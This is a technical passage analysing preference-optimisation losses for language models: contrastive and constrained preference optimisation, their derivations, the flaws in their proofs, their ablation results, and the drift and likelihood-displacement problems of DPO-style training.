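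For a single pair, the uniform loss equals $\log(1+e^{-z})$. The proof assumes that the ideal policy $\pi_w$ gives the preferred response probability 1 and the rejected response some probability $q$ between 0 and 1. Using $\pi_w$ as the reference model changes the loss to $\log(1+e^{-z}q^{-\beta})$. Adding the constant $\beta\log q$ gives $\log(q^{\beta}+e^{-z})$, which cannot exceed $\log(1+e^{-z})$ because $q^\beta$ is at most 1.

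The difficulty is that probabilities sum to 1, so if the preferred response has probability 1, the rejected response must have probability 0, and the constant $\beta\log q$ is minus infinity. Xu and colleagues also state the assumption in their conference slides, so it is not a slip in the written proof.

The proof can be repaired with the weaker assumption that the ideal policy gives the preferred response a probability $p$ below 1, as it should when a sentence has several good translations. The same algebra then works with $q/p$ in place of $q$, and the bound holds with a finite constant as long as $0 < q \le p$.

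The repaired theorem still does not justify dropping the reference model, so the case for doing so has to rest on experiments. Ordinary DPO measures movement from the starting model, which does not appear in the theorem. The theorem instead bounds the DPO loss relative to the ideal policy $\pi_w$. A policy identical to $\pi_w$ has a loss of $\log 2$, and the loss falls below that only if the policy favours the preferred response more than $\pi_w$ does. Minimising the bound is therefore not the same as approaching the ideal policy.

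### From constraint to penalty

Like the DPO loss, the preference term can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. To keep the policy near the preferred translations, Xu and colleagues add a constraint:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta;U)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]<\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The order of the two distributions differs from the KL penalty in PPO, which averages over responses drawn from the policy. This one averages over preferred responses, so a fixed dataset is enough to estimate the part that matters. The divergence expands to

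$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}[\log\pi_w(y\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)].$$

Training cannot change the first part. The second is the ordinary supervised loss on preferred responses. Moving the constraint into the objective with a weight $\lambda$, and setting $\lambda$ to 1, gives the final loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefer}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

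The limit $\epsilon$ no longer appears. To enforce it, an algorithm would have to measure the divergence during training and raise $\lambda$ whenever the divergence exceeded $\epsilon$. With $\lambda$ fixed, the policy settles where the two terms balance, whether or not that point satisfies the constraint. Under the paper's assumption that the ideal policy writes $y_w$ with certainty, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 would require the policy to give preferred translations a typical probability of about 90%, which is unrealistic for whole sentences. The constraint therefore motivates the likelihood term, but training does not guarantee that the model satisfies it.

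SLiC-HF (2023) had already combined the same likelihood term with a contrast between preferred and rejected responses that needs no reference model, as a comparison of losses in *ConfPO* (2025) shows. SLiC-HF's preference term has no effect once the gap between the two responses reaches a set margin, whereas the logistic term in contrastive preference optimisation weakens gradually as the gap grows.

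### Which term moves the policy?

Suppose the policy gives the preferred translation a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, so the rejected translation is about seven times as likely under the policy. With $\beta=0.1$, the scaled gap is $0.1\times(-40+38)=-0.2$. The preference loss is $-\log\sigma(-0.2)$, or about 0.80, and the likelihood loss is 40.

The likelihood term makes up 98% of the total, but the size of a loss does not determine how strongly it moves the policy. For that, the gradient matters:

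$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-(1+w)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+w\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x),\qquad w=\beta\,\sigma(-z).$$

In the example, $w = 0.1\times\sigma(0.2)\approx0.055$. The likelihood term pushes the preferred translation up with a weight of 1. The preference term adds 0.055 to that weight and pushes the rejected translation down by the same amount. Because $w$ can never exceed $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on the rejected response is always less than a tenth of the weight on the preferred one. Judged by these weights alone, the method is close to supervised fine-tuning with a small correction.

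When the preferred and rejected translations are nearly identical, much of the preference gradient cancels, and the rest comes mostly from the places where they differ. The likelihood gradient still covers every word of the preferred translation, including those the policy would have generated anyway.

This balance changes if the software averages the likelihood loss over tokens. Suppose both translations have 40 tokens. The likelihood loss is then 1 instead of 40, and its pull on the preferred translation falls from 1 to 0.025, less than half that of the preference term. Published versions of the loss differ on exactly this point:

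| Version | Preference term | Likelihood term | Likelihood pull for each unit of preference pull on $y_w$, in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, as printed | Summed over tokens | Summed, weight 1 | 18 |
| *ConfPO* | Summed | Summed, weight $\lambda$ | $18\lambda$ |
| *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* | Summed | Averaged over tokens, weight 1 | 0.45 |
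| *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* | Averaged, with a margin of 10 | Averaged, weight $\lambda\beta$ | About $\lambda$ |

The third version comes from a survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), which writes the likelihood term with a symbol it defines as a per-token probability. *RainbowPO* (2024) prints the same formula but classifies the method as having no length normalisation. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) uses the last version as a baseline. The margin in that version is so large that the preference term stays near full strength on almost every pair, which makes the method noticeably different from the original.

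The weighting in public software is less clear. Hugging Face's defaults are a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a likelihood weight of 1, and the documentation for Twinkle, another training library, shows the same values. Hugging Face's documentation indicates that the preference term sums over tokens, but it describes the likelihood loss only as a "mean". The company's general language-modelling code averages over tokens, as a forum post titled *Alternative Language Modeling Loss Calculation* notes, so this loss probably does too. If so, the most common implementation gives the preference term far more influence than the printed formula does, and the effect grows with response length. For a 400-token response, the likelihood weight of 1 would be equivalent to a weight of only 0.0025 on a summed loss.

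The same trainer can also implement SimPO, another method without a reference model, by switching off the likelihood term and using a length-normalised loss with a margin. It can also combine CPO and SimPO. A score for "CPO" in a results table is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the settings.

### What the ablations support

Xu and colleagues trained ALMA on the same preferred translations with different parts of the loss. The scores below are averages over five languages:

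| Loss | KIWI-XXL, into English | KIWI-XXL, from English | XCOMET, into English | XCOMET, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA as it was) | 81.50 | 82.66 | 86.74 | 92.76 |
| Likelihood term only | 81.99 | 82.42 | 88.40 | 92.54 |
| DPO | 81.36 | 82.07 | 86.58 | 92.25 |
| DPO plus likelihood term | 82.42 | 84.74 | 89.05 | 93.53 |
| Contrastive preference optimisation | 82.43 | 85.74 | 89.11 | 94.05 |

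Training on both terms gave better results than training on either alone. The likelihood term alone improved translation into English but slightly worsened translation from English. The gap of 3.3 KIWI-XXL points between the second and last rows for translation from English is easier to explain if the code averaged the likelihood loss over tokens. If the code summed the loss, a correction of less than a tenth would have had to produce the whole gap.

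Most of the advantage over DPO comes from the likelihood term. Adding it to DPO raised KIWI-XXL by 1.06 points for translation into English and 2.67 for translation from English. Replacing the reference model with the uniform distribution then added only 0.01 and 1.00. According to the calibration that Xu and colleagues use, people would agree with a KIWI-XXL difference of 1.00 about 75% of the time, and with a difference of 0.01 no more often than chance. The corresponding XCOMET difference from English is 0.52, which implies 60–65% agreement. These results suggest that dropping the reference model is harmless in this setting and perhaps slightly helpful, but they are much weaker evidence that it improves translation in general.

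The comparison is a limited test of DPO because Xu and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO's usual default, and describe no search for better settings. They also used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET to choose the training pairs, which is a bigger problem for judging the quality of the final translations than for testing DPO.

Near misses were important as rejected examples. In another run, the team replaced the rejected translations with damaged copies of the preferred ones, deleting words with a probability of 15% and swapping neighbouring words with a probability of 30%. The KIWI-XXL score for translation from English fell from 85.74 to 83.13, which removed most of the gain over the original ALMA. The score for translation into English fell only from 82.43 to 82.18.

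This is probably because a competent model already assigns scrambled text a low probability, which makes the gradient weight $w$ small. If the rejected response in the worked example had a log-probability of −90 instead of −38, $w$ would drop from 0.055 to about 0.0007, and the pair would add almost nothing to the training signal from the supervised loss.

The source of the translations also mattered. Leaving out ALMA's own translations clearly lowered scores for translation from English, and leaving out GPT-4's lowered scores for translation into English. Because ALMA was the model about to be trained, the first result is some evidence for including responses close to the policy, even in offline training. This evidence is indirect because removing one source also leaves only two candidates to rank.

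### Savings in memory and time

According to Xu and colleagues, DPO needs twice the memory and twice the forward-pass computation of their method, because DPO runs each response through a second model.

A doubling is close to the worst case. The frozen reference model needs far less memory than the policy being trained, so it adds only about an eighth to memory use when developers train all the weights, before counting working memory. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass and involves only the policy. The reference model's extra forward pass therefore lengthens a training step by about a third when developers train all the weights, or by about half with LoRA, where the backward pass takes less compute.

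Developers can also avoid keeping the second model in memory during training. The responses in offline training never change, so the reference model can score each one once before training starts. EasyDeL, another training library, supports this for DPO. With LoRA, the policy and the reference model can share the frozen weights and differ only in the small number of added weights, 12 million in ALMA's case. Contrastive preference optimisation still avoids the initial scoring pass and some complexity, but its memory advantage over a careful DPO implementation is small.

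### The same name in sequence-level training

A second method, also called contrastive preference optimisation, uses a different loss. Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025) propose it in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* to address a mismatch between supervised training and generation. In training, the model learns to predict each token after correct human-written text, but when it generates a response it has to continue from its own words. They wanted a training signal about whole responses that required no preference labels.

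Their method treats the human-written response $y_1$ as preferred and generates $K-1$ inferior alternatives automatically. With $\hat r_j=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)\big)$, the implicit reward from DPO, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{\hat r_1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\hat r_j}}\right].$$

With $K=2$, this is the DPO loss. It keeps the reference model and has no likelihood term, so it lacks both changes that define the translation method.

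The alternatives can be the model's own responses, responses to other prompts, copies of the human text with 15% of the tokens resampled, or copies cut off early. Feng and colleagues also tried ranking the alternatives by how similar their embeddings (numerical representations of text) are to the human response's embedding, and training the model to reproduce the whole ranking.

The method was tested on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions with human-written responses. GPT-3.5 judged how often a model's response was more helpful than the human one. OpenLlama-3B, a small open model, won 50.5% of comparisons after supervised training, 56.0% after training against its own responses, and 64.3% when the loss also used the ranking. DPO reached 55.5%. A half-point difference is well within chance on 1,000 test prompts, so only the version with the ranking clearly beat DPO. DPO also had only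 one rejected response per prompt, which GPT-3.5 had been asked to make unhelpful, while the new method had 11 alternatives, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the loss.

Results on continuing Wikipedia text were weaker. With passages from other articles as the alternatives, the method won 45.5% of comparisons, compared with 50.8% for supervised training. The win rate reached 53.8% only when Feng and colleagues averaged the two models' weights, with the supervised model counting for 90% of the average. They suspect that the alternatives were too noisy.

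## Constrained preference optimisation

The margin in constrained preference optimisation is meant to help when the reference model strongly favours the wrong response. Yang and colleagues derive it from their theorem on when DPO and RLHF are equivalent. The theorem has a serious gap, but the loss may still be useful even if the theorem doesn't hold.

### When the optimum keeps the wrong order

The argument concerns the gap between the log-probabilities that a policy gives to the two responses in a pair:

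$$\delta_\pi = \log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x).$$

The gap is positive when the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. For the optimal policy of the shared objective, $Z(x)$ cancels and the gap is

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta},\qquad \Delta r = r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l).$$

Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the preferred response is 20 lower than for the rejected one, which makes the rejected response about 485 million times as likely. With a reward gap of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the reward adds 10 to this difference of −20. The optimal policy therefore has a difference of −10, and the rejected response is still about 22,000 times as likely. Making the preferred response more likely would require a $\beta$ below 0.05 or a reward gap above 2.

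Yang and colleagues call $\delta_{\pi^*}>0$ the implicit assumption behind DPO. It holds for a pair when $\delta_{\text{ref}} > -\Delta r/\beta$. Their theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the dataset meets this condition.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, they found that 45.5% of their training pairs violated the condition at $\beta=0.1$. The reference gap had a standard deviation of 46.69, while $\Delta r/\beta$ averaged only 0.20, so the reward seldom reversed the reference model's order.

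The violation rate depends on the scale of the rewards. An average of 0.20 at $\beta=0.1$ implies an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges would then choose the preferred response 50.5% of the time. The labels are probably more reliable than that, and the reward model probably just scores responses within a narrow range. Multiplying every score by 50 would raise the average reward gap to 1. If the reference gaps are roughly normally distributed, the violation rate would then be about 37%, lower but still substantial.

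Length probably explains much of the spread. If the preferred and rejected responses both average a log-probability of −0.5 per token, and the preferred one is 40 tokens longer, the gap starts at −20.

It is also unclear whether a good policy has to meet the condition. A policy could answer a question well 99% of the time, using a million equally likely wordings, and give one particular bad answer the other 1% of the time. Each good wording would then be about 10,000 times less likely than the bad answer. Although this policy is nearly always right, its gap is about −9, close to the optimum in the example above.

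### The undesirable solution space

A policy can improve on the reference model and still favour the rejected response. Yang and colleagues call the set of such policies the undesirable solution space:

$$\mathcal U = \{\pi:\ \delta_{\text{ref}}<\delta_\pi<0\}.$$

In the example, it covers every gap between −20 and 0. The DPO loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.31 by the time the gap reaches −10, so a developer who watches only the loss sees steady progress.

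The optimum of the shared objective also lies in this space, since its gap is −10. The paper accepts this as the right trade-off between reward and drift. Its case against DPO therefore depends on two further claims, that DPO's updates become too weak to bring the gap up to zero and that DPO has a different goal from RLHF.

The first claim is partly right. DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-\beta(\delta_\theta-\delta_{\text{ref}}))$, where $\delta_\theta$ is the current policy's gap and $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference gap. In the example, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 at a gap of −10 and 0.12 at zero. For a pair that starts at −60, the weight at zero is only about 0.002. The slowdown is therefore mild for moderate disagreements but severe for extreme ones. The paper also says that a strongly negative reference gap makes the gradient small. However, every pair has a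 weight of 0.5 at the start of training, regardless of its reference gap.

### Does the divergence depend on one label per pair?

The second claim depends on how the labels arise. Under the Bradley-Terry model they are random: with a reward gap of 1, judges choose the better response 73% of the time and the worse one 27% of the time. Let $p$ be the first of these probabilities and $u=\beta(\delta_\pi-\delta_{\text{ref}})$. The expected DPO loss on the pair is

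$$-p\log\sigma(u)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-u).$$

Its derivative, $\sigma(u)-p$, is zero when $\sigma(u)=p$. Because $p=\sigma(\Delta r)$, the minimum is at $u=\Delta r$, or $\delta_\pi=\delta_{\text{ref}}+\Delta r/\beta$. This is the gap of the KL-regularised optimum, which is −10 in the example. The calculation does not depend on the sign of that gap, so with enough noisy labels DPO and RLHF agree on the pair whether or not the implicit assumption holds.

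With one label per pair, each pair is labelled in only one direction, as if $p$ were 1. The loss then has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap grows. DPO therefore diverges from RLHF on every pair, including those that the reference model ranks correctly. In the example, it pushes the policy past −10 and eventually past zero, so in the limit it follows the label more closely than RLHF does.

The proof of the theorem switches between these two cases. It uses Bradley-Terry probabilities to show that equivalence holds when the condition is met. To show that equivalence fails otherwise, it counts labels in one direction only, so that slightly raising the optimal policy's gap lowers the loss. The same step would lower the loss on pairs that meet the condition. Yang and colleagues are similarly inconsistent in the appendix, where they first say that DPO's optimum has an infinite gap and later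 take the gap to be $\delta_{\text{ref}}+\Delta r/\beta$ when they calculate what their margin adds.

The stated condition therefore does not distinguish cases where DPO and RLHF are equivalent from cases where they are not. That depends more on how noisy the labels are and how closely training fits them. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, and a large model can fit those labels very closely, so DPO can overshoot the RLHF optimum in practice. A model that generalises across similar prompts averages over their labels to some extent, which limits the overshoot.

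Other work questions the equivalence on different grounds. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* argues that the link to RLHF becomes unclear once training includes the optimisation constraints inevitable in practice. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* points out that the DPO loss may have several minimisers, only one of which has the required linear relationship with the true reward. *C2-DPO* derives the same loss from a problem that limits KL divergence only on the responses in the dataset. These objections apply even when the reference model ranks every pair correctly, and they seem better founded than the sign condition.

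### From a bonus to a margin

To favour the labelled order, Yang and colleagues add a term to the RLHF objective:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}[\delta_\pi].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the preference dataset. The new term adds a bonus, weighted by $\gamma$, for larger gaps. It imposes no hard constraint on the policy, despite the method's name.

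As written, this objective has no maximum. The bonus includes $-\gamma\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, which grows without limit as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero, while the reward and the KL divergence can stay finite. One proof relies on strict concavity, but the objective is convex in $\pi(y_l\mid x)$ wherever that probability is below $\gamma/\beta$. The "optimal policy" in the derivation is therefore at best a local optimum.

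Setting the derivative to zero gives, for a single pair,

$$\Delta r=\beta(\delta_{\pi^*}-\delta_{\text{ref}})-\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The last term depends on the unknown policy $\pi^*$. The authors replace $\pi^*$ there with the reference model, so the term becomes a fixed margin $m$ for each pair, and then follow the DPO derivation:

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\delta_\theta-\delta_{\text{ref}})-m\big)\big],\qquad m=\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

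With $\gamma=0$ this is DPO. The extra cost is negligible, because DPO already needs the reference model's probabilities. A positive margin keeps the updates strong for longer. For the pair that starts at −20, a margin of 1 changes the weights as follows:

| Current gap | Weight in DPO | Weight with a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| −10 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| +10 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

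Like DPO, the method has no likelihood term, so the preferred response can still become less likely during training.

### The guarantee and its threshold

According to the paper, the margin moves the optimum to $\delta_{\text{ref}}+(\Delta r+m)/\beta$. In the example, the gap becomes positive when $m$ exceeds 1. For a whole dataset, the guarantee requires $\gamma$ to be at least

$$\gamma^*=\max_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal D}\ \frac{\max\{0,\,-\beta\delta_{\text{ref}}-\Delta r\}}{1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

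The same $\gamma$ applies to every pair, so it must be large enough for the worst one. Developers do not know the true reward gaps, but they can compute a higher threshold by setting the gaps to zero. According to the paper, when $\gamma$ exceeds this threshold, the optimal policy ranks every labelled pair correctly and so lies outside $\mathcal U$.

The formula for the new optimum assumes that the margin always favours the better response. In training, it favours whichever response is labelled as preferred. If 27% of the labels on the example pair favour the worse response, minimising the expected loss with a margin of 1 leaves the gap at about −3.5. Raising the gap to zero takes a margin of about 1.4.

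Yang and colleagues also explain the method geometrically, using the limit of very large $\beta$. In this limit, DPO behaves like a ranking loss that stops updating the policy once its gap exceeds the reference gap, even if both are negative. Their loss raises this stopping point, and they state that their threshold makes it non-negative, but for the example pair that threshold raises it only from −20 to −10. The limit also does not describe training at $\beta=0.1$ well, because DPO's updates then weaken gradually and do not stop at the reference gap.

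A positive margin changes the solution even on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly, so the method replaces the original objective. A developer who wants the reference model to have less influence could instead lower $\beta$, in DPO as well as in RLHF, though this permits more drift from the reference model on every response. The new objective is better only if the labels are more trustworthy than the reference model. The paper's impact statement warns that adhering more strictly to the preference data may amplify its biases.

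### The size of the margin

The margin contains the inverse probability of a whole response, which is enormous for any long text. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −220 and the rejected one −200. With $\gamma=0.25$, the value used in the main experiments, the margin is about $10^{95}$. The weight on the pair is then 1 at any gap the policy could reach, so training keeps widening the gap at full strength. In addition, 32-bit floating-point numbers cannot represent the inverse probability once a log-probability falls below about −89.

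With margins this large, almost any positive $\gamma$ exceeds the threshold, but the link to the modified objective no longer holds. The paper's bound on the error from replacing $\pi^*$ with the reference model requires $\gamma$ to be at most $\beta/(2e)$, even in the most favourable case. At $\beta=0.1$ that limit is 0.018, less than a thirteenth of the value used.

The appendices also give a simpler version, which is DPO with a fixed margin of $2\gamma'$ for every pair. One passage describes this as the most practical form, while another recommends the full formula. The paper does not specify which version produced its results. By definition, $\gamma'$ is $\gamma$ times an average of the same inverse probabilities, so it is just as large unless developers choose it by hand.

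Judging by the scores, the experiments do not appear to have used the full formula. That formula would give every pair a weight of 1 at any ordinary value of $\gamma$, so changing $\gamma$ from 0.15 to 0.20 should make almost no difference, but in the paper's tests it raised the length-controlled win rate by six points. A constant margin, or one based on average per-token probabilities, would fit that result better.

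With a constant margin, however, the guarantee would fail at the values tested. Setting $\gamma'=0.25$ and $\beta=0.1$ raises the target gap by only 5, from −10 to −5 in the example. A pair with a reference gap of −47, about one standard deviation below zero, would need a $\gamma'$ of about 2.3.

### A hard version, E-CPOC

Conservative explicitly constrained preference optimisation (E-CPOC) starts from the problem of maximising the usual RLHF objective subject to an actual constraint, $\delta_\pi\ge\gamma$ for every labelled pair, so $\gamma$ is now a minimum gap. This formulation avoids the runaway bonus. For a single pair, the solution is the larger of $\gamma$ and the ordinary optimum $\delta_{\text{ref}}+\Delta r/\beta$. With $\gamma=1$, the gap in the example moves from −10 to 1.

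The correction needed to get there depends on the reward gap, which an offline method without a reward model does not know. Yang and colleagues assume the worst case, a reward gap of zero, and use the margin

$$m=\beta\,\Phi,\qquad \Phi=\frac{1}{\tau}\log\big(1+e^{\tau(\gamma-\delta_{\text{ref}})}\big).$$

The parameter $\tau$ controls the smoothness of $\Phi$. When $\tau$ is large, $\Phi$ is close to $\gamma-\delta_{\text{ref}}$ if the reference gap $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is below $\gamma$, and close to zero otherwise. In the example, $\Phi$ is 21 and the margin is 2.1. The margin depends on a difference between log-probabilities, so it stays within an ordinary range for long texts.

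The worst-case assumption makes the method overshoot the constrained optimum. On the paper's assumptions, the expected loss is minimised at a gap of $\max(\gamma,\delta_{\text{ref}})+\Delta r/\beta$, which is 11 in the example. The constrained optimum would make the preferred response 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one, whereas E-CPOC makes it about 60,000 times as likely. The paper proves only that E-CPOC's gap is at least as large as the constrained optimum's, although it describes the two as provably equivalent.

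Noisy labels are a bigger obstacle here than for the soft version. No policy can satisfy all the constraints if two judges label the same pair in opposite ways, or if labels form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The proofs assume random labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which will produce such conflicts if judges compare the same responses often enough.

### Results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

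The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a dataset labelled by the reward model ArmoRM. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge answers to user requests. AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
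| Starting model | 14.22 | 13.47 | 19.2 (17.8–20.7) |
| Contrastive preference optimisation | 18.94 | 15.95 | 26.6 (25.0–28.4) |
| DPO | 24.60 | 25.09 | 28.9 (27.2–30.4) |
| SimPO | 23.48 | 25.91 | 30.0 (27.3–32.3) |
| Constrained preference optimisation | 25.15 | 26.57 | 32.6 (30.7–35.0) |

Constrained preference optimisation has the highest score in every column, but most of its leads are small. Yang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for AlpacaEval 2. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 25% has a standard error of up to about 1.5 points. That is roughly the size of the method's length-controlled lead over DPO and more than twice its lead over SimPO. On Arena-Hard, its confidence interval overlaps with SimPO's and lies just above DPO's. There is therefore moderate evidence that it improves on DPO but only weak evidence that it improves on SimPO.

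None of the comparisons includes PPO or any other on-policy method, so they cannot show whether the margin brings DPO closer to what RLHF would have produced, which is the question that motivates the theorem.

IFEval checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, such as a word limit. Under strict scoring, constrained preference optimisation reached 35.12% accuracy, DPO 34.01% and SimPO 33.83%. The benchmark has 541 prompts, so the lead over DPO is six prompts. Under looser scoring, constrained preference optimisation reached 43.99%, RDPO (a DPO variant that penalises length) 43.62% and DPO 40.67%.

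### Results with a corrupted reference model

A more direct test of the mechanism began by damaging the reference model. The team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from part of the dataset, then used the rest for preference training. The original AlpacaEval 2 judge, a GPT-4 model, was no longer available, so GPT-4.1 judged these runs:

| Data used to damage the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO, length-controlled | Constrained preference optimisation, length-controlled |
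|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.23 | 27.60 |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.48 | 27.35 |
| 40% | 60.0% | 15.98 | 24.34 |

The leads of 8 to 12 points are much larger than those in the main experiment and are the best evidence for the method. The team also tracked the share of training pairs in $\mathcal U$. This share started at zero, because the policy was identical to the reference model, and rose as the gaps began to improve. It then fell quickly with the margin, whereas under DPO many pairs remained just below zero. This pattern fits the account of weakening updates.

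The test does not show that the margin is the best remedy. Any method that moves further from a bad starting point should do well here, and the comparison includes neither DPO with a smaller $\beta$ nor SimPO, which has no reference model to keep it near that starting point. More damage also meant less data for preference training, so the rows differ in both damage and amount of data.

The paper describes its method as robust to the damage, but another table suggests a sizeable drop in its score. With an undamaged reference model, the same judge and $\gamma=0.25$, the method scored 33.97, compared with 27.60 after the mildest damage. The table has no matching DPO result, so it does not show how much DPO's score fell.

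That 33.97 is also far above the 26.57 in the main experiment, which used the same $\gamma$. The new judge may explain part of the difference, but it cannot explain why the average answer length fell from 1,879 to 1,702. The two results must come from different training runs or generation settings. Scores from the two sets of tables are not comparable.

### Varying the margin

The 33.97 comes from a sweep over $\gamma$, again with GPT-4.1 as judge:

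| $\gamma$ | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20.45 | 26.46 |
| 0.15 | 20.87 | 26.32 |
| 0.20 | 27.08 | 32.56 |
| 0.25 | 28.36 | 33.97 |
| 0.30 | 26.31 | 31.40 |
| 0.35 | 26.10 | 30.92 |
| 0.40 | 27.53 | 32.87 |

Results are fairly stable for $\gamma$ of 0.20 and above. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop below 0.20 to a margin too small to correct the violations, but a correction that grows gradually with $\gamma$ would not obviously produce such a sudden jump. A row for $\gamma=0$ would have supplied the missing DPO result. Performance peaks at the value used in the main experiment. If the team chose $\gamma$ from this sweep, it tuned the method on one of the benchmarks it reports, which would favour the method slightly.

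The team did not test E-CPOC, which the paper lists among its limitations. However, one baseline replaces negative reference gaps with zero and then applies the ordinary DPO loss, which is equivalent to E-CPOC with $\gamma=0$ and no smoothing. Its length-controlled win rate was 23.86, ten points below constrained preference optimisation under the same judge. Removing the negative targets was evidently not enough to produce the gain, and E-CPOC with a positive $\gamma$ would have to do considerably better than this baseline to match the soft version.

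## Staying close to the reference model

DPO and related methods compute their loss only on the responses in a preference dataset. The policy can shift probability towards other responses without changing the loss, so these methods limit drift less reliably than their derivation suggests. PPO instead estimates the KL divergence from the reference model on responses sampled from the policy during training. If an unusual response becomes common, it soon appears in a batch and incurs the KL penalty.

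### A three-response example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the only preference pair records that A is better than B. Two policies both make A nine times as likely as B:

| | Close policy | Drifted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B and C | 0.81, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.09, 0.01, 0.90 |
| DPO loss, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.59 | 0.59 |
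| DPO loss with a margin of 1 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Likelihood loss on A | 0.21 | 2.41 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0.33 | 1.79 |

The DPO loss is the same for both policies because it depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. The margin in constrained preference optimisation raises both losses equally and favours a larger ratio, which either policy could reach by making B even less likely.

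The likelihood term in contrastive preference optimisation differs between the two policies because A is rare under the drifted one. But a policy that always writes A minimises this term, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.80, more than twice that of the close policy.

Under PPO, 90% of the drifted policy's responses would be C. At $\beta=0.1$, each would cost $0.1\times\log 9$, or about 0.22.

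DPO permits the drifted policy because the losses are equal, but training would not necessarily reach it. If training could adjust each response's score separately, the DPO gradient would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. Once A was nine times as likely as B, the probabilities of A, B and C would be about 0.84, 0.09 and 0.06, with a KL divergence of 0.35. But in a language model all responses share the same parameters, so an update for A and B also changes C's score.

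### Likelihood displacement

The drifted policy generates the preferred response much less often than the reference model does. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement*. The average log-probability of the preferred responses falls during training, even though the loss also falls. They call the displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

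Training a model to prefer one answer over another can make the preferred answer less likely, even with a single prompt and one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and raised the probability of "Yes", among other words. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but there the gains went to harmless variants such as "yes".

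A simplified model shows how "Yes" can gain. Suppose the network represents each word by one number for how much it expresses agreement, with +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". A word's score is this number times a value $h$, which the network computes from the prompt, plus a constant. Favouring "No" over "Never" by changing $h$ requires raising it, which helps "Yes" most. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with the probabilities of A, B and C above, "Yes" reaches 94% by the time "No" is nine times as likely as "Never".

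Real models represent each token $z$ by a long output vector $W_z$, but the theorem Razin and colleagues prove has the same form. For one-token answers, the log-probability of any other token changes in proportion to $\langle W_z,\,W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$, apart from a term that is the same for all such tokens. When the two answers are similar, much of what their vectors share cancels in the difference, and what remains may have little to do with the meaning of the preferred answer.

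For longer responses, they derive a similarity score, called CHES, from the model's hidden embeddings. These are the vectors $h$ that the network computes from the prompt and the text so far:

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle \sum_k h_{x,y_{w,<k}},\ \sum_{k'} h_{x,y_{l,<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h_{x,y_{w,<k}}\Big\|^2.$$

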